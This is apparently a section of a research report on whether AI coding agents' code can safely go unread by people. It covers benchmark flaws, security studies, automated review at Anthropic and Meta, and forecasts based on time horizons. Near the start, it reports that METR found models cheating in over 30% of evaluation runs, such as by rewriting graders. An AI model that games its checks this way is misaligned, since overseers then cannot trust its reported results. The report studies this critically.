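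Tests miss faults because they check only the cases someone thought to include. *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence up to July, cites an audit of the 30 best agents on SWE-bench. About one in five of the patches counted as solutions were wrong but passed because the tests were weak. The review also reports that METR found that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs, for example by rewriting parts of the grader.

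Tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. Michels and colleagues report that an OpenAI audit found serious defects in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench problems that o3 could not solve reliably. This happened less often in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had failed on 27 problems and found valid ones for only one problem.

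Some of the 95.0% may also come from memorization. In the same audit, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to avoid this problem. The best score in tests run by the benchmark's makers was about 60%, but they had not yet tested the June models.

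Michels and colleagues note that the tests agents write for their own code now run reliably but are still worse at detecting faults than tests written by people. When a model writes tests with the aim of getting a passing result, the tests tend to confirm what its code already does. If the model has misinterpreted the request, the same error can appear in both the code and the tests, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

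### New programs and old ones

Michels and colleagues think that most of the disagreement about AI coding comes from conflating two kinds of work. They conjecture that AI helps people write new programs, but that the benefit shrinks in mature codebases or even becomes a loss. They reason that agents do well where something can check the result, such as a compiler, a crash to reproduce or a complete specification. In an old codebase, much of what a change must respect is in past decisions, odd cases and the memories of the people who work there rather than in a specification, and no test fails when an agent ignores it.

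The conjecture fits several results. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers were slower with AI on their own mature projects, while a quarter of the startups in one 2025 class at the investor Y Combinator had AI write nearly all of their new software. But Michels and colleagues say that no study in their review set out to compare new and mature code. The studies that found gains also used different models from those that found losses, so the kind of code may explain less of the difference than it seems to. To settle the question, a study would have to have the same developers use the same model on both new and mature code.

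By May 2026, the analytics firm Faros AI was following 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Michels and colleagues report that individual developers kept their gains in output, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. More bugs per developer could simply mean that each developer ships more code. That can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, because the measure already accounts for the number of changes. The rise could reflect larger changes, hurried reviews or worse code, but the data don't distinguish between these causes.

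Developers also seem to be refactoring less, meaning they spend less of their work reorganizing code without changing what it does. GitClear, another analytics firm, found that refactoring fell from about 25% of all changes to about 10% as AI tools spread. Refactoring keeps old code easy to change, so the decline could make later work harder. The share could also have fallen simply because developers are producing much more new code.

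A second review found little solid evidence on longer-term effects. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) analyzed 266 sources published up to 9 September 2026, 190 of them blogs, company reports and other material from outside academic journals. Most of the comparable sources report short-term productivity gains and long-term maintenance costs, but Siddeeq and colleagues rate the evidence for both as weak because some of these sources report the opposite. The researchers also rate the evidence on short-term quality and defects as weak.

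The review rates the evidence on long-term quality and productivity as moderate. This rating reflects how many sources support a finding, how good they are and whether they agree, not the size of the effect. Much of the literature is opinion or personal experience. Of the 146 sources that deal directly with vibe coding, only 58 are empirical studies or evaluations of tools, and 22 of the 109 sources that discuss productivity offer only assertions.

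Neither review isolates code that nobody read. Siddeeq and colleagues count as vibe coding any work in which a developer describes what is wanted and an AI writes and revises the code, however closely the developer checks it. Michels and colleagues define vibe coding as this report does, but point out that the productivity studies mostly measured developers who stayed involved and checked the output. If checking catches any problems, unread code should do worse than these studies suggest. How much worse depends on how carefully the developers checked, which the studies rarely record.

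### Security

Security faults are the easiest kind to miss when you only run a program. Claude built the login page that created an account for anyone who typed in an email address. Every honest user could log in, so a test that checked for this would have passed. Someone would find the fault only by trying to log in without permission, or by reading the code with such an intruder in mind.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a December 2025 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, shows that agents' code can work and still be insecure. It tested agents on feature requests from real open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-agent harness, wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 10.5%. About five out of six working solutions therefore had a security hole. Hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

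That rate is much higher than a team should expect on ordinary work, because Zhao and colleagues chose requests for which human programmers had also written vulnerable code. They show that an agent makes the mistakes people make where mistakes are easy, and that functional tests don't catch them, but not that agents are less careful than people. They also tested a model from May 2025, several generations before Fable 5.2.

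The striking security results of 2026 are mostly about finding vulnerabilities. Michels and colleagues report that an AI system from the firm AISLE found all twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in January. In May, a report from Anthropic's restricted Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data, but the maintainers confirmed only one. A model that can find vulnerabilities in other people's code may well be able to find them in its own if asked, but that doesn't mean it avoids them when someone asks only for a feature.

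Overall scores for late-2026 models are a poor substitute for such a test. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from doing cybersecurity tasks, which lowers their GDPx scores. A low cybersecurity score may mean that the model could not do the work or that a filter blocked it. In either case, a team cannot tell from the score how often the model leaves a security hole in an ordinary web application.

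### What the evidence supports for different kinds of code

Agents do best on routine work such as simple web endpoints. Michels and colleagues conclude that writing code is no longer the main difficulty in small, self-contained jobs with a complete specification. Frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the problems. Epoch's October 2026 results for coding and charts support the same conclusion for current models.

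That is good evidence that the code usually works, but a team that wants to stop reading it needs evidence that errors are very rare. In the earlier example with $20,000 at stake, skipping the reading saved money only when p was below 0.75%. Even a perfect score on 164 problems would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.8%. A team can get a tighter bound by keeping a record of its own endpoints, which are similar enough to each other for the count to build up quickly. Willison's confidence in Claude Code on such endpoints is plausible, though no public benchmark is large enough to confirm it.

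Reading the code of a personal tool with little at stake isn't worth the time, however unreliable the agent is. The evidence on reliability matters more for deciding whether to believe the tool's output. Ho's web page from February and GPT-6 Astra's experiment from October both ran and gave wrong results, so at least one new generation of models has not removed this risk. Someone who vibe codes a budget calculator should work through a few cases by hand before relying on it, which doesn't require opening the code.

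For mature codebases, the most direct evidence still comes from 2025 models. In METR's study, maintainers of established projects would have sent back about half of the patches that passed the tests. Later models probably do better, given how much test scores have risen since and how quickly code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But high SWE-bench scores are weak evidence of this, because METR found those scores misleading. The longer-term problems are even less certain. A team that stops reading changes to an old system in late 2026 is acting on a reasonable guess about its agents, and will probably discover some of the problems only when it next has to change the affected code.

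The case for leaving code unread is weakest when the code is security-critical, and a better benchmark score would do little to strengthen it. If a newer model cut the share of insecure solutions on Zhao and colleagues' tasks tenfold, about one working solution in twelve would still have a vulnerability. Those tasks are unusually easy to get wrong, but so is much of the code that handles passwords, payments and permissions.

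The losses are also larger. If a serious fault would cost $1,000,000 and reading a change costs $75, a team can justify skipping review only if readers would find such a fault in fewer than one change in about 13,000. To be 95% confident of that, the team would need about 40,000 changes without one, all from the same model and the same kind of work. Benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, and hardly any team could collect that much evidence before its agents changed.

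## How much agent-written code already goes unread, and how was that decided?

Most organizations say their developers still read AI-generated code before merging it. By late 2026, though, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies were merging some changes without waiting for a human reviewer, and a few developers had almost stopped reading code. The autonomy that people had debated as a future possibility was already in use for simple, low-risk changes. Some teams allowed this after months of measurement, while some developers only noticed afterwards that they had stopped reading.

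### Willison's change of practice

During a podcast interview he wrote up in May 2026, Willison realized he was no longer following his own 2025 rule against committing production code he couldn't explain to somebody else. He found this "quite upsetting" and wondered whether it was responsible to use code he hadn't reviewed.

Willison defends the change by comparing his agent to the team whose image-resizing service he once used without reading its code. He has begun to treat agents' code as the same kind of "semi-black box". But a person on that team had written the code and a colleague had probably reviewed it, whereas nobody has read his agent's code if he hasn't.

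Willison worries about the normalization of deviance, a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that landed safely, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. Someone who doesn't read code is especially vulnerable to the same drift, because a change with a hidden security hole looks just like a correct one until somebody exploits the hole.

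Willison can also no longer rely on some of the signs he used to judge software by. A hundred commits, a good description and thorough tests once showed that somebody had taken care over a project. He can now produce a project like that in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether it is any good, even when it is his own. He trusts software more if somebody has used it every day for two weeks. Daily use will expose crashes and many wrong results, but it probably won't expose a page that lets strangers log in.

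His trust also depends on the model. In July 2026 he told two members of the Claude Code team that he could rely on Opus 4.8 to write a simple web endpoint, but didn't know how to quickly build the same trust in the newer Fable. Cat Wu replied that her team runs each new model on a large set of test cases and checks that it does better than the old one. The team had built up those cases while removing people from its own code review.

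### How the Claude Code team removed human reviewers

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Willison's transcript of that conversation, has Wu's description of the process. It took more than six months:

1. People reviewed every change.
2. The team identified files in which its AI reviewer was catching every issue, and stopped requiring a person to review changes to those files.
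3. After each incident, the team found the pull requests that had caused it and improved the AI reviewer so that it would catch them. It added them to a test set, so that later versions of the reviewer would have to catch them too.
4. By July, the AI reviewer had sole charge of many changes to the "outer layers" of the product. Code owners, the people responsible for particular parts, still read every critical change to the core. Any change to the system prompt, for example, needs its owner's approval.

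This is close to the method of reading changes for a while and counting the faults that readers find and the automated checks miss. Wu didn't say how many changes the team checked before it exempted a file, and "every issue" can only mean every issue that somebody knew about. Once people stop reading, the team learns of a missed fault mainly when it causes trouble, so a fault that stays hidden never enters the test set. Having people read a random sample of the exempt changes would help find these faults.

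Human review at Anthropic may not have been very thorough before the company introduced its AI reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that only 16% of pull requests had received substantive comments before the change, compared with 54% afterwards. Some of the other 84% may have needed no comment. But Anthropic's customers said that reviewers skimmed many of their pull requests instead of reading them carefully. If the same was true at Anthropic, the AI reviewer was partly replacing skimming, which is easier to improve on than careful reading.

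The team expected the boundary to keep moving. In June, Fiona Fung, its director of engineering, still wanted experts to review security-sensitive code and legal risks, and designers and product managers to judge taste. But what people are needed for today "might look different with the next model", she said in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026). She also said that engineers used to ask whoever wrote the code about it, but now that Claude contributes to every change, they ask Claude first.

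By October the team's goal was for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who could be the author, and without any rise in incidents or reverts (changes undone after merging). Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that a classifier assigns each change to a tier that requires approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person. According to paddo (2026) in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post that objects to having Claude check its own work, these include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks.

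From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. That is good evidence that reading less didn't cause a surge of obvious faults. It doesn't show that the new process caused the improvement, because the models that write and review the code also got better over those months. The total number of reverts may also have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%.

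The October post also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported. That was probably true of most large programs long before AI, since each programmer knew only some parts. Comprehension debt becomes a bigger concern when there are parts that nobody knows. This is most likely in the outer layers of Claude Code, because no code owner has to read the changes there.

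Other teams can now buy a similar process. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes Claude Ship, three agents that review pull requests, fix the problems they find and, in a test version, approve changes. A team uses branch protections and, optionally, a policy file to control when a change may merge. Osmani advises developers to run the reviewer a few times first to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong. A team that skips this step could copy Anthropic's settings in an afternoon without gathering evidence about its own code, as Anthropic did.

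### Where other teams draw the line

Meta has automated review on an even larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that sorts changes by who or what wrote them, excludes ineligible ones and gives the rest a risk score. Changes that also pass an AI review and final automated checks can merge. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Not all of the merged changes came from agents, and some authors will have read their own changes, so the number that were both agent-written and unread is smaller.

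Meta built RADAR to review low-risk code changes automatically because its human reviewers were falling behind. The number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and a shrinking share of changes got a timely review. When Meta raised the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR's approval rate rose to about 60%. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes for their low risk, so these changes should do better than the rest even if RADAR's review adds nothing. A fairer test would compare them with equally low-risk changes that people had reviewed.

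CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, also merges most of its low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told VentureBeat that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

Other teams and developers follow a general rule instead of deciding change by change. The security company StrongDM forbids people to read the code in what it calls its "software factory". Conor Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter about AI, announced in *My Robot Army* (October 2026) that he no longer reads code, and he told his readers to stop too unless they work on critical infrastructure or on software that could kill someone. He sets the task and its constraints, his agents gather evidence that the result works, and another model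 checks the evidence. He then questions that model about exceptions and about decisions that need his judgment. The advantage of a blanket rule like StrongDM's is that nobody can mistake a quick skim for a safeguard, so the team knows that its tests have to catch everything.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on what a failure would cost, how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a new program with no users can rely mostly on good tests to check a change. The same change needs much closer review in a payments product that a team will maintain for years.

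David MacIver's team, by contrast, reads all the code that Claude writes for Hegel, a tool that tests programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. As of April 2026, the person submitting a change read the code, then a colleague read it too, and they still caught bad mistakes (MacIver, 2026). When the team gave Claude more freedom early on, the result was "a complete mess". Claude had a detailed specification for how the parts of the program should exchange messages, but it substituted a simpler design that sent every message through a single channel, and MacIver wrote that part by hand. Careful reading makes particular sense for a testing tool, because a fault in it can hide faults in every program people test with it. MacIver still hopes that a future model will do much of the work of rewriting Hegel's core in another programming language.

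### What the counts show

Nobody has measured the share of all agent-written code that goes unread. The best public figures come from GitHub, and they appear to show people reading more of it over time. Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects and found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen almost to the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

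They interpret this as early carelessness giving way to normal habits. Alternatively, early users of agents may often have worked alone on small projects, where nobody reviews anything, and larger projects with stricter rules may have started using them later. The figures exclude companies' private code and stop before Willison's May post and the Claude Code team's July account.

A second figure in the study supports the opposite conclusion. The developer who had prompted the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the equivalent share for human-written ones was 21.5%. So whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on how researchers classify that developer. The table shows why, assuming for simplicity that all these figures describe the same pull requests and that 14% of each kind had no human reader.

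| Who read the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14% | 14% |
| Only the developer who prompted the agent or wrote the code | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| Somebody else | 45.9% | 64.5% |

If researchers treat the agent as the author, they can count the developer who prompted it as an independent reviewer. By that measure, 86% of agent-written pull requests were independently reviewed, compared with 64.5% of human-written ones. If they treat the developer as the author, the figure for agent-written pull requests drops to 45.9%.

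Each definition suits a different purpose. For finding faults, the developer who prompted the agent is a partly independent reader. They didn't write the code, so they may notice mistakes in it, but they will probably miss any that come from their own misunderstanding of the task. For spreading knowledge through a team, one reader isn't enough. Only the first row of the table concerns code that no person has read.

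Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that their oversight weakened over time, as they approved more of the agents' changes and commented less. Both findings could be true, because more projects may require a review while each reviewer looks less closely. Fewer comments could also mean that the agents' code had improved. GitHub's records show that a person approved a change but not whether they read it.

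In a later survey, from November 2026, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for the survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored.

Much of that review is shallow, though. 58% of respondents said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which means they hardly read it. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

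CodeRabbit profits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't cope, so the figures about overload deserve some caution. The 82% is also a share of people, not code. Wang and colleagues report that the number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. An engineer there would count the same in such a survey as one at a company that merges ten a day. If the companies that produce the most code also read the least of it, the share of code that goes unread could be much larger than the share of companies that leave code unread.

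### A decision or a slide?

Critics doubt that people are deciding to leave code unread. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, compares programmers who use AI to passengers in a bobsled, who feel in control but can only go down the track. In her account, programmers start by using AI to complete lines of code, then let agents explore ideas, then let agents write the code while promising to review all of it, and finally stop reviewing. She thinks most people who use these tools are moving toward that last stage, and notes that Willison went from his golden rule to his confession in little more than a year.

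In her account, programmers are tempted to check a little less at each stage because they want to work faster. Understanding and checking a program has always taken longer than writing it, so anyone who reviews everything an agent writes gives up most of the time the agent saves.

Lemmer-Webber illustrates how hard it is to check code with an experiment from Ka-Ping Yee's dissertation on voting machines. Yee and a colleague hid three bugs (one easy to find, one medium and one hard) in about 100 lines of a voting program and told expert reviewers which lines to search. After about 20 hours of combined effort, the reviewers had found the easy bug, one of them had also found the medium one, and nobody had found the hard one. Lemmer-Webber concludes that people have no hope of reviewing the volume of code that AI produces.

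The experiment makes reading code look less useful as well as harder. If experts miss a bug they are looking for in 100 lines, a tired colleague will probably miss it in 1,000, and a team that stops reading loses less protection than it seems to. But Yee chose bugs that an insider could have used to alter an election. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot, so the result is better evidence about sabotage than about everyday review.

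Lemmer-Webber's description fits Willison well, since he realized what he was doing only when he heard himself say it. It fits the Claude Code team less well, because the team made the change one group of files at a time, kept people reviewing the core code, and said in advance what would count against the change. Wang and colleagues treat the rates of reverts and incidents as a guardrail. They write that if either rate rises, the team has only moved human time from reviewing code to fixing it.

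Even so, the pressure she describes was present in the deliberate cases. Meta automated review because its reviewers couldn't keep up, and Wang and colleagues say that reading line by line is close to impossible at their team's pace. Reviewers have limited time, so this can be a good reason to read less. But it doesn't show that the unread code is safe, and a team under such pressure has a motive to accept weak evidence that it is.

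In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organization applies its guidelines inconsistently, and a further 42% said it leaves the standards to each team. Only 22% said their organization tracks the defects that get past review and reach users. Organizations that don't track these defects could read less and less of their agents' code without noticing any effect on quality until something serious went wrong.

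## What do measured trends say about when agents could work unreviewed?

Forecasts of when agents will no longer need a human reviewer usually start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. It has grown exponentially, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026. But if an agent fails half its tasks, somebody has to check all of them. Leaving code unreviewed depends on failures becoming rare, and people dispute the assumptions needed to estimate from this trend when that will happen.

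### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR has since added tasks but kept the procedure, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less.
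2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, close to 100% for very short tasks and falling toward zero for long ones.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A horizon of two hours describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals were also new to each task, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire, and someone who knows the project would need less.

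In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 5 hours 20 minutes, with error bars from under 3 hours to just over 12. A month later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

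METR was running out of long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

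The doubling time depends on the start date. In January METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks, as the older task set gave 165 days since 2023. Four months is therefore a reasonable fast case and seven months a reasonable slow one.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that shift would move a forecast by about five months.

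### From half the time to almost always

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Anyone estimating horizons for higher success rates has to assume a shape for the curve that relates success rate to task length.

The simplest assumption comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps, the agent had to get every step right, and it couldn't recover from a mistake. Success then declines as radioactive material decays. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

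2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

If horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models would reach a horizon of 100 hours around spring 2027. In Ord's model, an agent with that horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 1.45 hours, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. Raising the task length for 99% success to 100 hours would take another 6.1 doublings, or about two years at the same pace. For 99.9% success, it would take 9.4 doublings, or a little over three years.

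METR's fitted curve has a different shape. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. In a revised version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. The table uses a factor of five for METR's curve, which makes β about 0.86.

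| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours | Success rate | Longest task at that rate | Doublings to reach 100 hours | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 99% | 1.45 hours | 6.1 | 24 | 43 |
| Ord's constant failure rate | 99.9% | 9 minutes | 9.4 | 38 | 66 |
| METR's curve | 99% | 29 minutes | 7.7 | 31 | 54 |
| METR's curve | 99.9% | 2 minutes | 11.6 | 46 | 81 |

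Both curves may overstate how long a task agents can complete reliably, because in both the failure rate falls to zero as tasks get shorter. If an agent gets 1% of even the easiest tasks wrong, for example by misreading the request, it can't succeed 99.9% of the time at any task length until that rate falls.

### Which curve fits better

Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably fail less often per minute later in a task. He drew on an analysis by Hamilton, which fitted a curve whose failure rate can rise or fall. Zhao reports that the leading models came out between 0.6 and 0.9 on Hamilton's scale, where 1 would mean a constant rate. For an agent with a 100-hour horizon, those values mean that the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is between 5 and 54 minutes. METR's data therefore favour a curve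 with more failures on short tasks than Ord first assumed, so high reliability would arrive later.

Zhao proves that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are much harder than others. The agent fails the hard ones early, so the ones it is still working on later are mostly easy. The curve therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it works. METR's results do vary a lot from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

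That variation helps a team that can tell which kinds of change its agent always gets right. The team could stop reading those changes and keep reading the rest, as the Claude Code team did with its files. But METR's six attempts per task are too few to identify such work. Even if an agent succeeds on all six, we can be 95% confident only that it fails that task less than about 40% of the time.

Experiments that vary the length of a single kind of task are closer to Ord's first idea. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covered nine models and 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which success shrinks by a constant fraction with each added step. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed, so a good record on short tasks would not have predicted the collapse.

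In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. In Ord's model, splitting a two-hour job into two one-hour jobs doesn't change the chance that both halves succeed. If Zhao's result carries over from the experiments' artificial task to programming, splitting the job would raise that chance.

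The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most of the 99% and 99.9% lengths in the table are within the 2-to-30-minute range or at its edge, so they could grow quickly at first and then slow down.

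### What this means for an ordinary change

Few teams would merge a hundred hours of work as a single change, so the dates in the table assume a stricter standard than most teams need. METR's November update suggests a horizon of roughly 40 hours for the best models. On changes that would take a person two hours, an agent with that horizon fails 3.4% of the time in Ord's model and 7.0% on METR's curve.

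In the earlier example with $20,000 at stake, reading a change cost more than it saved once fewer than 0.75% of changes still contained a serious fault after the tests. In the worst case, every failure is serious and gets past the team's tests. To stay below 0.75%, the agent would then need a time horizon of about 180 hours in Ord's model or 580 hours on METR's curve. Agents would reach those horizons in 9 to 15 months if horizons double every four months, or in 15 to 27 months if they double every seven.

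Better tests shorten the wait considerably. If they catch three quarters of the failures, the agent can fail 3% of the time, which requires a time horizon of only 46 to 113 hours. Current agents have almost reached that horizon in Ord's model and are about six months away on METR's curve at the faster rate. Halving the share of failures that the tests miss has about the same effect as doubling the time horizon.

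Higher stakes lengthen the wait before agents could work unreviewed. With $1,000,000 at stake and no help from tests, the wait is between two and a half and six years, depending on the curve and the doubling time. The same trend can therefore support dropping review of routine features in 2027 and keeping it for payment code into the 2030s.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

All of these dates depend on the assumption that real changes resemble METR's tasks, and METR warns that they don't. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the results, while most work depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of the codebase. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. Similarly, maintainers in METR's other study rejected about half of the patches that had passed tests.

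People who extrapolate the trend can reply that if agents have shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks, they will only reach a given horizon later. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons there were shorter or longer. If agents' horizon on real work is always a tenth of their horizon on METR's tasks, it lags by 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

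The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is bigger and growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on agents' success at work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and dates based on METR's doubling time are too early by an unknown amount.

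Naam's comparison has weaknesses. METR hadn't measured most of these models, so he estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If one in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon look shorter than it is. The figures also come from research work, much of which is harder to specify than a routine web feature.

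OpenAI's results suggest that a task's length is a poor guide to whether agents will fail at it in real work. Agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If the chance of failure were the same for each minute of a task, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks should manage 80% of tasks up to about 50 minutes long. Naam puts that 80% length at 12 minutes. So OpenAI's agents fail more short tasks than their record on long ones would predict, perhaps because the type of task matters more than its length. For example, they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

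In its November update, METR found a similar split between checkable work and work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

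Programming includes work that tests can check and work that is hard to test, such as keeping code easy to maintain. People may therefore be able to use test-based time horizons to predict when unread code will work, long before they can predict when it will be easy to maintain.

### Whether the trend will hold

*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that horizons were growing tenfold a year because developers were rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending, it can't keep growing faster than spending as a whole. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is still a tenfold gain per year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared so far.

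METR likewise sees no evidence of slowing in its data, but notes that the early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential, so a slowdown could begin without much warning. If horizons double every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, the 99% length in Ord's model reaches 100 hours in about 34 months instead of 24, and the 99.9% length reaches it in about 57 instead of 38.

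Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. The uneven steps that Nguyen and Fithian found are an example. A team deciding whether to read code only needs to predict how often agents will fail at a given kind of task, not measure capability in general. Lewis's point still weakens that prediction, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and the choice of scale affects the prediction.

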